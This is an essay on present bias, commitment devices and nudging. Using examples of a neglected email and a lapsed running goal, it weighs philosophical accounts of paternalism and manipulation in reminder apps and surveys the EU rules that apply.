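Partial naivety can make a commitment device leave people worse off than having none. Suppose the recipient of the colleague's email has a β of 0.8 but believes it will be 0.9 tomorrow. They expect waiting to look better than replying by only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so they agree to an immediate penalty of 0.7 for each day without a reply, thinking that will be enough. The next day, their β is still 0.8, so waiting looks better by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. They incur the penalty and don't reply, and the same thing happens the day after. A penalty of 1.3 would have made them reply on the first day, so they would never have incurred it.

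Andor and colleagues cite a savings product in the Philippines as a case where this kind of help did harm. Customers chose their own penalties, and the economist Anett John found that more than half later defaulted. A limit that people can easily lift, such as Patterson's, avoids this danger because failing carries almost no penalty, but it also has less power to change what they do.

Limits seem to work on phones too. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in 2022 that people used social media substantially less when they could set limits on their own future screen time. As in Patterson's trial, the limits restricted something that people wanted to do less of. Software can easily enforce such limits by blocking a website or closing an app, but getting someone to answer a difficult email is harder. An email program could block everything else until they reply, but few people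 would put up with that, and they would still have to spend half an hour writing the careful advice that the colleague wants.

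## Which of a person's wishes counts as their own goal?

Booked sessions, reminders and website limits support a person's earlier decision when they now feel like doing something else. Suppose a user tells a calendar app in January that they want to run three times a week. They go regularly at first, but in March they dismiss every prompt. The app's designers have to favor either the January decision, by continuing the prompts, or the March ones, by stopping them.

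Companies can say that they only help people do what they want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* popularized the term, set a similar standard when they said their nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". But people judge differently at different times, and the standard doesn't specify which judgment counts, so it may be less free of paternalism than it sounds.

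### Before the nudge or after it

The economist Robert Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase "as judged by themselves". It can refer either to what people would choose if they made no errors, which an outsider has to work out, or to what people acknowledge wanting even while they give in to temptation. Sugden thinks the second meaning respects people's own judgement but covers far fewer cases.

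Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied with examples. In one, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor texts him. He already wanted to take the medicine before the text arrived, and he is glad of the text afterwards. Sugden does not object to this case, and a reminder to someone who simply forgot to go running is of the same kind.

In Sunstein's example, Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to quit. Sunstein describes him as both a planner, who looks ahead, and a doer, who acts on the desire of the moment. The pictures strengthen the planner. They meet the standard if Ted welcomes them both before and after he quits.

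Mary's case is harder because she is happy with whichever health plan she gets by default, cheap or comprehensive, so her approval afterwards is no guide to which default to choose. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer, although it still rules out plans she would dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

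The runner has Ted's problem and perhaps some of Mary's. In January they would have welcomed prompts in March, but when March comes they dismiss them. By June they might be glad that persistent prompts had got them running again, or just as glad of their free evenings if the app had stopped sending them. Their answer in June could therefore support whichever design the app had used.

Sunstein says that he and Thaler embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the standard is meant to constrain it. He compares a nudge to a satnav, which is paternalistic about means because its route is presumed to be better than the driver's, but which leaves the choice of destination to the driver. Sugden replied in 2018 that if satnavs are paternalistic, then so are chefs and car mechanics, and the word loses any useful meaning.

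A narrower definition of paternalism, which Sugden borrows from Julian Le Grand and Bill New, works better here. It covers government actions meant to correct a person's failure of judgement for their own good, and it can apply to companies too. By this definition Luke's text message isn't paternalistic, because he forgot his medicine and didn't misjudge anything. Repeated prompts to the March runner are paternalistic if the designers send them because they think the runner is wrong to stay at home.

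### The case for the January plan

In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that people who don't discount exponentially will generally make plans and then depart from them, unless they find a way to bind themselves. Thomas Schelling later wrote about self-command, the tricks people use to control their own later behaviour, such as putting the alarm clock across the room. One of his examples is a smoker who destroys their cigarettes in disgust, swearing never to smoke again, and three hours later goes looking for an open shop.

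Most people's sympathies are with the smoker who destroyed the cigarettes. The beta-delta model gives some reasons for this. Suppose that a run takes 6 units of effort on the evening and brings later benefits worth 7, with β at 0.8 and δ at 1:

- in January, a run in March looks worth 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 0.8
- on the evening itself, it is worth 0.8 × 7 − 6 = −0.4
- by the long-run standard, which sets β to 1, it is worth 7 − 6 = 1

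The conflict here is deeper than in the example of the colleague's email. The recipient always preferred replying at once to never replying, but on a March evening the runner really would rather skip that day's run.

The argument for overruling them is that they hold this view only on the evening itself. On every earlier day they think the run is worth the effort, and if they go, they will probably be glad the next morning, when the effort is over. Under the long-run standard, which O'Donoghue and Rabin favour and Ericson uses, their view on that one evening doesn't override their view on the other days.

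The runner may also still agree with the goal as a whole. Suppose that on the first of the thirteen March evenings they could commit to either all thirteen runs or none. They would value the first run at −0.4 and the other twelve at 0.8 each, a total of 9.2, so they would choose to run. A present-biased runner objects only to the run due that evening, but that is the run they have to decide about each time.

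### The case against giving the planner the last word

This assumes that the runner's calm judgement favours the plan, which may not be true. Sugden imagines Jane, who usually picks cream cake over fruit in a cafeteria, although she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she resolves to avoid cake but can't resist it. She might instead say that she will eat better when she is older, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that she makes resolutions but doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. If Jane gives the last of these answers in a calm moment, Sugden argues, nobody can claim that choosing the cake goes against her own judgement. The runner could say the same about a New Year's resolution.

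Sugden guessed that few people would blame their choices on a lack of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 online workers whether they had some problem with self-control, and 70% agreed that they did, while 22% disagreed. Sugden replied that the question covered any problem, large or small, in any part of life. The question also began with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge.

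Sugden would rather measure self-control problems by counting the people who use tools openly offered for self-restraint. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of the total. This figure probably understates the problem, because people who are naive about their lack of self-control see no need for such a button. But these people don't help Thaler and Sunstein's case much, because they don't judge themselves to have a problem, so an outsider has to make that judgement for them.

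Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a deeper objection, to the idea of the planner itself, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioural economists tend to picture a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. The economist's task is then to remove the errors and find out what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

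They illustrate the point with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has unlimited knowledge, memory, intelligence and self-control. Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there is no formula for weighing one against the other. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whatever is in front of him, as Joe does. Similarly, perfect self-control would let the runner carry out any decision about tonight, but it wouldn't help them judge how much an evening on the sofa is worth.

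Some defenders of the approach think it can do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* relies instead on structural rationality, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology, but it doesn't obviously help with the runner, who could make their attitudes fit together by dropping either the plan or the wish to stay at home.

In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a 2020 exchange about their book, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman question whether a broken plan is a failure. They describe people as negotiating between a desire to indulge and a desire to wait, and they see no reason why the negotiation should end before the person has tried the plan. When the time comes, the plan may prove more burdensome than expected, better options may have appeared, or the person's preferences may have changed. On this view, the runner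 tried a way of getting fit and learned that it didn't suit them.

Rizzo and Whitman concede that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan could be a sign that someone isn't learning. Infante and colleagues similarly accept that a model with two selves may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. So a user who sets the same running goal every January and drops it every March is better evidence for the planner's side than someone who has done it once.

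### Judging welfare when choices conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They treat the time of a choice, like the default setting, as a circumstance that may affect behaviour but doesn't change the options. They accept that conflicting choices may leave some options unranked.

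Tonight's run is such a case, because the runner chooses it in January but not tonight. One could favour the January choice because it was free from temptation, or tonight's because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. The app could ask the runner which decision should count, but they would have to answer before the evening. Their answer would also be a choice made at a distance, so it couldn't show that such choices are better.

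Bernheim and Rangel do exclude choices people make when they aren't paying attention, forget something relevant or wrongly predict the consequences, because such choices are a poor guide to their welfare. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit.

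Under this rule, a nudge to answer the colleague's email is well justified. The recipient waited because they wrongly expected to reply the next day, and once that choice is discarded, the remaining evidence suggests they would rather reply than never reply. For the runner, the answer depends on why they stopped. If they badly underestimated the effort in January, the January choice is the one to discard. If they are present-biased and knew what they were choosing both times, the rule leaves the conflict between the two choices unresolved.

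A second way to reduce conflict is to count only the decisions people make all at once and ignore those they make in a series of steps. With the figures above, the runner would then choose all the remaining runs over none on any March evening when at least two runs are left. This supports the goal as a whole without relying on the long-run standard, though it doesn't settle whether to run tonight.

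Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, under this second rule and ordinary budget constraints, the best lifetime plan is the one that looks best at the start. If the first period is short, the result is close to the β = 1 standard. The start has this special status partly because nobody can observe how people would trade off past consumption. The result also gives the January plan less authority than it seems to, because once a later period arrives, other courses of action count as optimal alongside the original plan.

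### Weakness, new information or a changed mind

Forgetting can't explain the runner's behavior in March, because they saw the prompts and dismissed them. The table shows what the model implies if the runner is present-biased, if they have learned that running is harder than they thought, or if they now care less about its benefits.

| Explanation | Effort | Benefit | Value of a run tonight | Value of a run in three weeks |
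|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 6 | 7 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| New information | 8 | 7 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Changed mind | 6 | 5 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

The runner dismisses tonight's prompt in every case, so dismissals alone can't distinguish the explanations. The app could learn more by asking in March whether the runner wants to run in April. A present-biased runner would say yes, and someone with a bad knee or a new interest in swimming would say no.

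A yes isn't conclusive, because someone who is too optimistic about their time would also say yes, expecting April to be quieter. The app could show them how many sessions they missed in March and ask again, since Breig and colleagues found that this kind of feedback made students' plans more realistic. People may also say yes because they like to think of themselves as runners. Arranging to run with a friend or paying to enter a race would be better evidence than a yes, because it takes effort or money.

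A runner who says no may have new information or may have changed their mind. Asking why is the simplest way to find out, and the answer matters because a runner with a bad knee might be able to do a different sport. Offering a shorter run would be a poor test, because if it reduced the effort to 5 and kept the benefit at 7, a present-biased runner would accept it too.

An unchanged goal is weak evidence that the user still wants it, since they may just be putting off the small effort of deleting it. A user who lowers the goal to one run a week, however, has made a decision about the goal itself. Rescheduling a reminder is probably a better sign of continued interest than dismissing it, as Halder and colleagues' data suggest.

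Even a long record of broken plans can be consistent with sensible behaviour. Suppose running is worth 10 to someone on one evening in four, when they have plenty of energy, and −2 on the others. The average is 1, so if they have to decide in advance, it makes sense to book every session. They will still skip three quarters of the sessions, even if they have no present bias.

In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) consider people who may learn something between making a plan and carrying it out, and who like options less the further those options are from their favourite. They prove that revised plans rule out consistent preferences only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which is rare.

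The runner in March did reverse their choice every time. If their energy varied independently from one evening to the next, as in the example, they would have only about a 2% chance of skipping all thirteen runs. But a single knee injury at the end of February would explain all thirteen. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify inconsistency when they can put a price on the alternatives, but a calendar app can rarely do this.

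The table may not list every cause. Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans in an experiment and tracked what they did over several dates. Many people reversed their choices and wanted to keep their options open, in ways that neither exponential discounting nor the usual models of present bias could explain.

### Why more data may not be enough

Rizzo and Whitman have long argued that policymakers don't know enough about people's true preferences and biases to correct their choices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hayek’s knowledge problem, as applied to new paternalism* explains that they liken this to Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy. A calendar app has an advantage over a legislator because it deals with one person at a time and can collect data on them for months. But most of that data is about behaviour, and the dispute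 is over whether behaviour reflects a person's true preferences or their biases.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a well-meaning company can go wrong by inferring users' wishes from their behaviour. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

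In one model of an online platform, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each post or video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. It wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average, where q is the chance that it still wants more after each item. The user sees an average of p/(1 − p) items more than this. If p and q are both 0.8, the forward-looking self wants five items on average and the user sees nine.

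A platform that measures only viewing might conclude that its users love the videos, even if its sole aim is to make them happy. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing the answer with how much they spend. They also suggest checking whether people are more satisfied after long sessions than after short ones.

The runner's app has a similar problem. If it learns only from dismissals, it will classify the user as not wanting to run and stop prompting, even if the user would say yes if asked about April. If it is instead designed to maximise completed sessions, it may push someone with a bad knee to run. A short question every month or so would help avoid both errors.

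In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the forward-looking self, though they acknowledge that the person could also be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Their results show how a company that defers to the forward-looking self could find out what that self wants, but they don't show that the company should defer to it.

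The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The runner might keep going if asked "Do you want to give up on your goal?" but stop if asked "Would you like your evenings back?" Sugden raises this difficulty with the example of Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses the benefits, but might regret it after reading a website that stresses the risks. If Thomas's judgement depends on the wording, the doctor can't use that judgement to decide which wording to use.

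Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could treat consistent preferences as a simplified model imposed on messy data, without claiming to have discovered what someone really wants. Likewise, an app could treat "three times a week" as a working assumption that expires after a few months unless the user renews it.

### Goals people typed, ticked or never mentioned

The runner at least chose the goal, but the app may have influenced that choice. If a form suggests three runs a week and the runner accepts, the number may reflect the suggestion more than what the runner wanted.

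The same goes for goals picked from a company's list, such as flossing in Timeful. Some users who ticked it may have already cared about flossing and only needed to see it listed. Others may resemble Mary, who is content with whatever plan she starts with. One way to tell would be to ask people to type their own goals before showing them the list. If hardly anyone typed "flossing" but many later ticked it, the list strongly influenced their choices. This test follows Sunstein's suggestion to look at what people select when they have to choose actively.

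A goal that someone typed has a better claim to be their own than one they ticked, but both are stated goals, and the user can later confirm whether they still hold. In terms of Sunstein's comparison, a product that infers a goal is like a satnav that guesses the destination from where the car has been before. The guess may be right most of the time, but the software is then choosing the goal as well as the means.

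Promises that software finds in sent emails are moderate evidence of the user's own goals, because the user did state an intention, but to a colleague and perhaps out of politeness. Incoming requests are weaker evidence.

This matters most for messages that people leave unanswered, where software can't tell procrastination from a decision not to reply. If the recipient of the former colleague's email has decided not to resume contact, they have already judged what is best for them, and there is no earlier plan for the reminder to support.

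Products should therefore be less persistent about inferred goals than about stated ones. When the runner dismisses a prompt, their January goal is still some reason to ask again later. But when someone dismisses a reminder about an email they never said they would answer, the dismissal is the only thing they have told the product about that email. The product should treat the dismissal as their decision unless a new message arrives or they ask for another reminder.

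## Is a reminder ever manipulative?

A product can pursue the right goal by the wrong means. Suppose the runner still wants to run three times a week. An app could remind them that tonight is a running night or warn them that their friends will see them fail. Most people would probably call only the warning manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The differences are easiest to see in particular designs:

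- A plain dated reminder: on Monday, the recipient of the colleague's email asks a calendar app to show "Reply to former colleague" at ten on Wednesday, and it does.
- A message moved up the inbox: after three days, the email program brings the colleague's message back to the top and asks whether to reply, as Gmail's Nudges feature does.
- A streak prompt: at eight in the evening, a running app warns that a nine-week streak will end at midnight.
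- A weak-moment prompt: a model learns from past responses when the recipient finds it hardest to say no, and shows "Reply to former colleague" then, perhaps at eleven at night after a long day.

The weak-moment prompt is hypothetical, but a program that learns from people's responses could start sending such prompts without anyone planning it if those sent at eleven at night get more replies.

### Does the prompt undermine reasoning?

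In a 2010 paper, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected that a nudge can leave every option open and still reduce people's control over what they choose. *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) quotes their concern about "the control an individual has over his or her evaluations and choices". Exploiting a flaw in how someone decides reduces that control, while giving them reasons does not. T. M. Wilkinson argued in 2013 that nudges manipulate people when their designers intentionally pervert the way people make decisions. A nudge with an opt-out can still be manipulative in this sense, because whatever distorted the decision may also keep people from opting out.

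Bypassing reason is hard to define exactly, but a more useful version of the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Moti Gorin, treats manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Limiting manipulation to influence that works entirely outside a person's deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, would exclude almost everything, including nagging and guilt trips. But if any influence other than giving reasons counted, so would dressing up for a job interview.

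In the runner example, a run tonight was worth −0.4 to the present-biased runner, −2.4 to the one who had found running harder than expected, perhaps because of a bad knee, and −2.0 to the one who had stopped caring about the benefits. A plain reminder doesn't change these values, so it can get people to run only if they had forgotten and think tonight's run is worth the effort.

If the streak warning makes staying at home feel 2.5 units worse, all three people go running, including the one with the bad knee. The warning works whether or not they have a good reason to stay at home. A milder fear, worth 0.5, would change only the present-biased runner's decision, but the app can't measure how much fear it causes or tell which runner it is warning.

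Moving a message up the inbox influences people partly through its position, which they may not think about. Cafeteria customers can take the food at eye level without thinking, but nobody can spend half an hour writing careful advice that way. The recipient has plenty of opportunity to decide that the reply isn't worth the effort.

The weak-moment prompt does worse on this test than its wording suggests. The recipient has much the same reasons to reply to the colleague at eleven at night as at ten in the morning, and the hour mainly changes how well they can weigh those reasons.

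### Is the influence hidden?

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". In their view, online manipulation typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, and digital services are well placed to find those weaknesses.

A prompt timed for a weak moment is the clearest case of a manipulative reminder. The recipient sees an ordinary reminder with nothing false in it, and cannot easily learn that the company used a model to send it at an hour when they would be tired.

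An inbox reminder is harder to judge because the recipient can see that the program has moved a message and is suggesting a reply, but not why it picked that message. Google has said that frequent contacts are one of the cues, which partly explains the selection but doesn't let anyone check a particular choice.

Streak prompts are a difficult case for the theory that manipulation must be hidden, because their influence is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative and can hardly fail to notice. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention may be hidden even when the influence isn't. For example, a company might present streaks as support for a healthy habit when it mainly wants people to keep opening the app. But this reply doesn't cover every case, since a teenager who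 nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the aim.

In 2013, Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen proposed a related distinction between transparent and non-transparent nudges. A nudge is transparent if the person can reasonably be expected to see both its purpose and how it works. The words "Look right" painted at London crossings, which would help American visitors who look the wrong way, are a transparent nudge. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate is using a non-transparent nudge, since few patients will notice that the wording is affecting them.

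Hansen and Jespersen also distinguish nudges that affect automatic behaviour from those that affect deliberate choices. They are most concerned about non-transparent nudges of deliberate choices, because people believe they have decided for themselves. The weak-moment prompt is one of these, since the recipient may think carefully about the email without ever knowing how the program chose when to send it. By contrast, most users of a running app can work out what a streak counter is for.

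### Does it produce a mistake?

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision.

The dated reminder easily passes the test, because it directs the recipient's attention to something they judged worth attending to on Wednesday. A message at the top of the inbox passes if it matters more than whatever it displaces, but the program can only estimate whether it does.

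Whether a reminder that prompts guilt is manipulative depends on whether the user has reason to feel guilty. "Your colleague has been waiting three days" may cause some guilt, which is appropriate if the recipient promised to reply by now. If they made no such promise, the same message encourages guilt over an obligation they don't have. This gives companies another reason to treat inferred goals more cautiously than stated ones.

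Whether a streak prompt is manipulative depends on whether the fear it creates is proportionate to what the user would lose. Nine weeks of regular running is worth protecting, but missing one evening barely affects a runner's fitness. A prompt that makes the runner feel that nine weeks of effort will disappear at midnight fails this test.

Philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about whether the manipulator's beliefs or the facts determine what counts as a mistake. Claudia Mills thinks manipulators must know that they are offering bad reasons, whereas Jason Hanna thinks the reasons must be bad in fact. So a designer who sincerely but wrongly warns a runner that one missed evening will destroy the habit is manipulating the runner by Hanna's standard but not by Mills's.

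The weak-moment prompt might pass Noggle's test, because it is true, relevant and calm. Michael Cholbi offers a way to close this gap by suggesting that manipulators can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Psychologists have struggled to replicate the finding that self-control runs down with use, but the model behind the prompt can work even if that theory is false, as long as this particular person gives in more often at some hours than at others.

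Pressure is also hard to explain with theories based on trickery, because someone can give in to nagging without any false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. He counts acting against one's better judgement as a mistake too, and claims that manipulative pressure works by causing it.

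This fits the runner with the bad knee, who thinks they should stay at home but goes out anyway. It is harder to apply to the present-biased runner. If their better judgement is the January plan, the streak prompt helps them follow it, and the pressure isn't manipulative by this account. If their better judgement is what they think this evening, the prompt gets them to act against it. So we can't use the theory to classify the prompt until we decide which of the runner's judgements has authority, and Sugden and Sunstein disagree about that.

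### How easily can people say no?

Saghai defends nudges that are easy to resist. He argues that a nudge preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves all the options open and people can resist its influence without effort. They can do this if they are able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it, and if their circumstances don't seriously weaken either ability.

A recipient who doesn't want to answer the colleague can easily ignore a calendar reminder or an orange label. The streak prompt is easy to notice, but some people find it hard to ignore, and someone who lies awake over a lost streak hasn't resisted it easily. The weak-moment prompt targets self-control. The app didn't make the recipient tired, but it timed the prompt for when tiredness would make refusing hardest.

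Saghai's test, whether a person could easily resist an influence if they didn't want to act, is less helpful when the person has no preference yet. He distinguishes influences that counter what someone wants, those that help them do it, and those that shape a preference where none existed. The test makes no sense in the third case, because the person has no settled wish to compare the influence with. Email reminders often fall into this case, since many recipients haven't decided whether a message deserves a reply.

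Judging whether a reminder can be resisted also requires deciding whose resistance counts. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose work Saghai builds on, suggested that public policy should use the predictable reaction of an average person as the standard. That is sensible for a cafeteria, where everyone passes the same shelves, but it works poorly for software that learns one user's habits, because this user may be unable to ignore a prompt at eleven at night that most people could.

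In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that changes continually as the system collects data on how the person responds, and that also draws on patterns in the behaviour of many other users. Such a prompt is much harder for outsiders to examine than the "look right" painted at a London crossing, which anyone can inspect and complain about. The prompt differs from person to person and from week to week, and users can't easily compare notes.

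Continual tuning doesn't in itself make a prompt manipulative. Google's Goals feature, for instance, used the sessions people postponed to look for better times. A system tuned to find when someone is free adapts to that person's reasons, but one tuned only to raise the response rate may come to rely on tiredness, guilt or fear, which can all make people more likely to respond.

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and a company could truthfully say that nobody intended to exploit tired people. Michael Klenk's theory handles this problem better than most. He argues that someone manipulates people by influencing them without caring whether the method shows them reasons to act. A team that trains a model on response rates and never checks why people respond would meet this description.

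### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to all four designs.

| Test | Plain dated reminder | Message moved up the inbox | Guilt or streak prompt | Weak-moment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermines reasoning (Hausman and Welch, Wilkinson) | No | Slightly, through position | Yes, if it works regardless of reasons | Yes |
| Hidden and exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | No | Only the selection is hidden | No, because it is open | Yes |
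| Causes faulty attitudes or attention (Noggle) | No | If it displaces something more important | If the feeling is out of proportion | Unclear |
| Hard to resist (Saghai) | No | No | For some people | Yes |
| Not transparent (Hansen and Jespersen) | No | Partly | Usually not | Yes |
| Continually tuned to the person (Yeung) | No | Partly | Only if personalised | Yes |

The tests differ most on the streak prompt. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden should accept it, while someone who objects to misplaced fear should reject many versions of it. People complain about both hidden influence and misplaced fear, which gives some support to Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has no strict definition. Cohen thinks a case is more or less manipulative depending on how many features it shares with clear examples.

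Anne Barnhill suggests that, in practice, whether an influence counts as manipulation matters less than which feature prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. This approach suits software design well because different problems need different remedies. A company can explain a hidden selection rule or reword a disproportionate warning. A prompt that reaches people when they are too tired to say no needs to be sent at a different time, because an explanation would do little for someone who is still tired.

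### Bringing a fact back to mind

Someone who has forgotten a promise isn't reasoning about it at all. A reminder restores a relevant fact and leaves them to decide what to do with it. By Noggle's standard, the reminder corrects faulty attention. Hausman and Welch should have little objection either, since people have more control over a choice they know they are making.

Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) treats many nudges as unobjectionable because they simply improve the information people have. A reminder may contain nothing new, but it brings back information people had forgotten, which affects their decision much as new information would.

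Even nudges that rely on mental shortcuts can be compatible with good reasoning. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many of these shortcuts are good rules for reasoning, and that people can depart from them when they see a better way. If an email program usually puts important messages at the top of the inbox, a user can reasonably treat the top message as probably important, and ignore it when it obviously isn't.

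This defence covers only people who have forgotten. If someone remembers the colleague's email but replies only after the fourth reminder of the day, that reminder probably worked by annoying them or making them feel guilty. A product can therefore turn a harmless reminder into nagging just by repeating it.

### What the reminder leaves out

Because attention is limited, whoever chooses what to remind people of also influences what they neglect. Suppose someone spends a free hour answering three messages that their email program has moved back to the top of the inbox, and never gets to one from a former colleague. All three deserved a reply, and the person thought sensibly about each. No individual nudge was false, hidden or hard to resist, yet together they largely determined how the person spent the hour.

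Parmer recognises this danger. Designers can rely on nudged people to guide themselves competently towards the designers' ends. Good reasoning offers little protection, because people reason about what they are shown. Most of the tests above also miss the problem, because they are applied to one prompt at a time. Noggle's standard for attention does better, but applying it requires comparing the prompt with all the messages the program didn't remind the user about.

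Designers can reply that every inbox has some order. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020), a survey of 87 kinds of nudge, notes that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral. An inbox sorted by date favours whoever wrote last, though recency is a poor measure of importance.

This shows that designers can't avoid influencing people, but not that every influence is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. That wouldn't excuse a man who deliberately bumped a job rival out the door just before it closed.

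Defenders of nudges sometimes make the more careful claim that a nudge only replaces an existing influence with another of the same kind. Putting the colleague's message at the top, for instance, replaces the influence of date order. Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that if this defence shows that typical nudges are harmless, it shows the same of a neurochemical intervention that seems plainly wrong. A defender could accept that conclusion, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of a feature in an email program. A stronger defence would show that the new order serves users better than the old one.

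The objection is much weaker against dated reminders, because the user chose what to bring back and when. Jesse and Jannach classify reminders as "decision assistance", which helps people accomplish their goals, and treat the order of options as a separate category. Gmail's Nudges feature reminds people about a message, which seems like assistance, but it also reorders the inbox based on a judgement they didn't make.

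### Can a good goal excuse a manipulative means?

A good goal clearly matters when we judge manipulation. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Few people would say he acted wrongly overall. His action seems to support her autonomy, since it protects a choice she made for herself.

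But it would still have been better if Irving had found another way to help her. This suggests there is something wrong with manipulation even when it does good, and that the good can outweigh the wrong. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy can also explain this, by saying that Irving briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy to protect it in the long run.

The streak prompt is similar in that it may help the runner keep a resolution they made in January. But the stakes are much lower, and the app could instead offer a shorter run, suggest running with a friend, or show the runner how many sessions they have completed this year. A good goal doesn't justify manipulation if an honest method would work nearly as well. The app also has much less information about the runner than Irving has about Tonya, so it will sometimes frighten people into returning to resolutions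 they have sensibly dropped.

A better excuse is that some manipulation isn't wrong. Few people object when a film plays on the audience's emotions or a footballer feints, because they expect it. A runner who enjoys streaks may think of them as a game in which a little anxiety as midnight approaches is part of the fun. That excuse depends on the runner having consented to the game.

Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks it looks bad because people think of extreme examples, and he counts as manipulation many small acts of tact that smooth over awkward moments. If the definition is that broad, calling the streak prompt manipulative wouldn't show that anything was wrong with it, and we would still have to ask how it affects the runner with the bad knee.

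### Where the law draws its line

Lawmakers need a threshold for manipulation that companies can follow and courts can apply, and ordinary reminders mostly fall well short of the one in current law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

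The weak-moment prompt might meet the earlier conditions, but half an hour of lost sleep isn't significant harm. A running app that repeatedly drove injured people to run would be a more plausible case. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its aims, so the lack of bad intent is not a complete defence. In non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission accepted that a system could learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

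Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that "deceive or manipulate" users, as EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* explains, and it doesn't require significant harm. But it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law. Email doesn't normally count as an online platform under the Act, so Article 25 probably doesn't apply to reminders in a private inbox.

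On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would fill this gap. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal uses wording similar to Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface, which would include the makers of email and calendar apps. Apple, Google and TikTok had told the Commission during its consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms.

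The proposal would also help bring free products within consumer law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which consumer law protects. A prompt that keeps someone in an app could then break the rules even if they never buy anything.

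A new blacklist would ban ten deceptive practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Depending on the final wording, the ban could cover a program that keeps asking about an email after the recipient has dismissed it.

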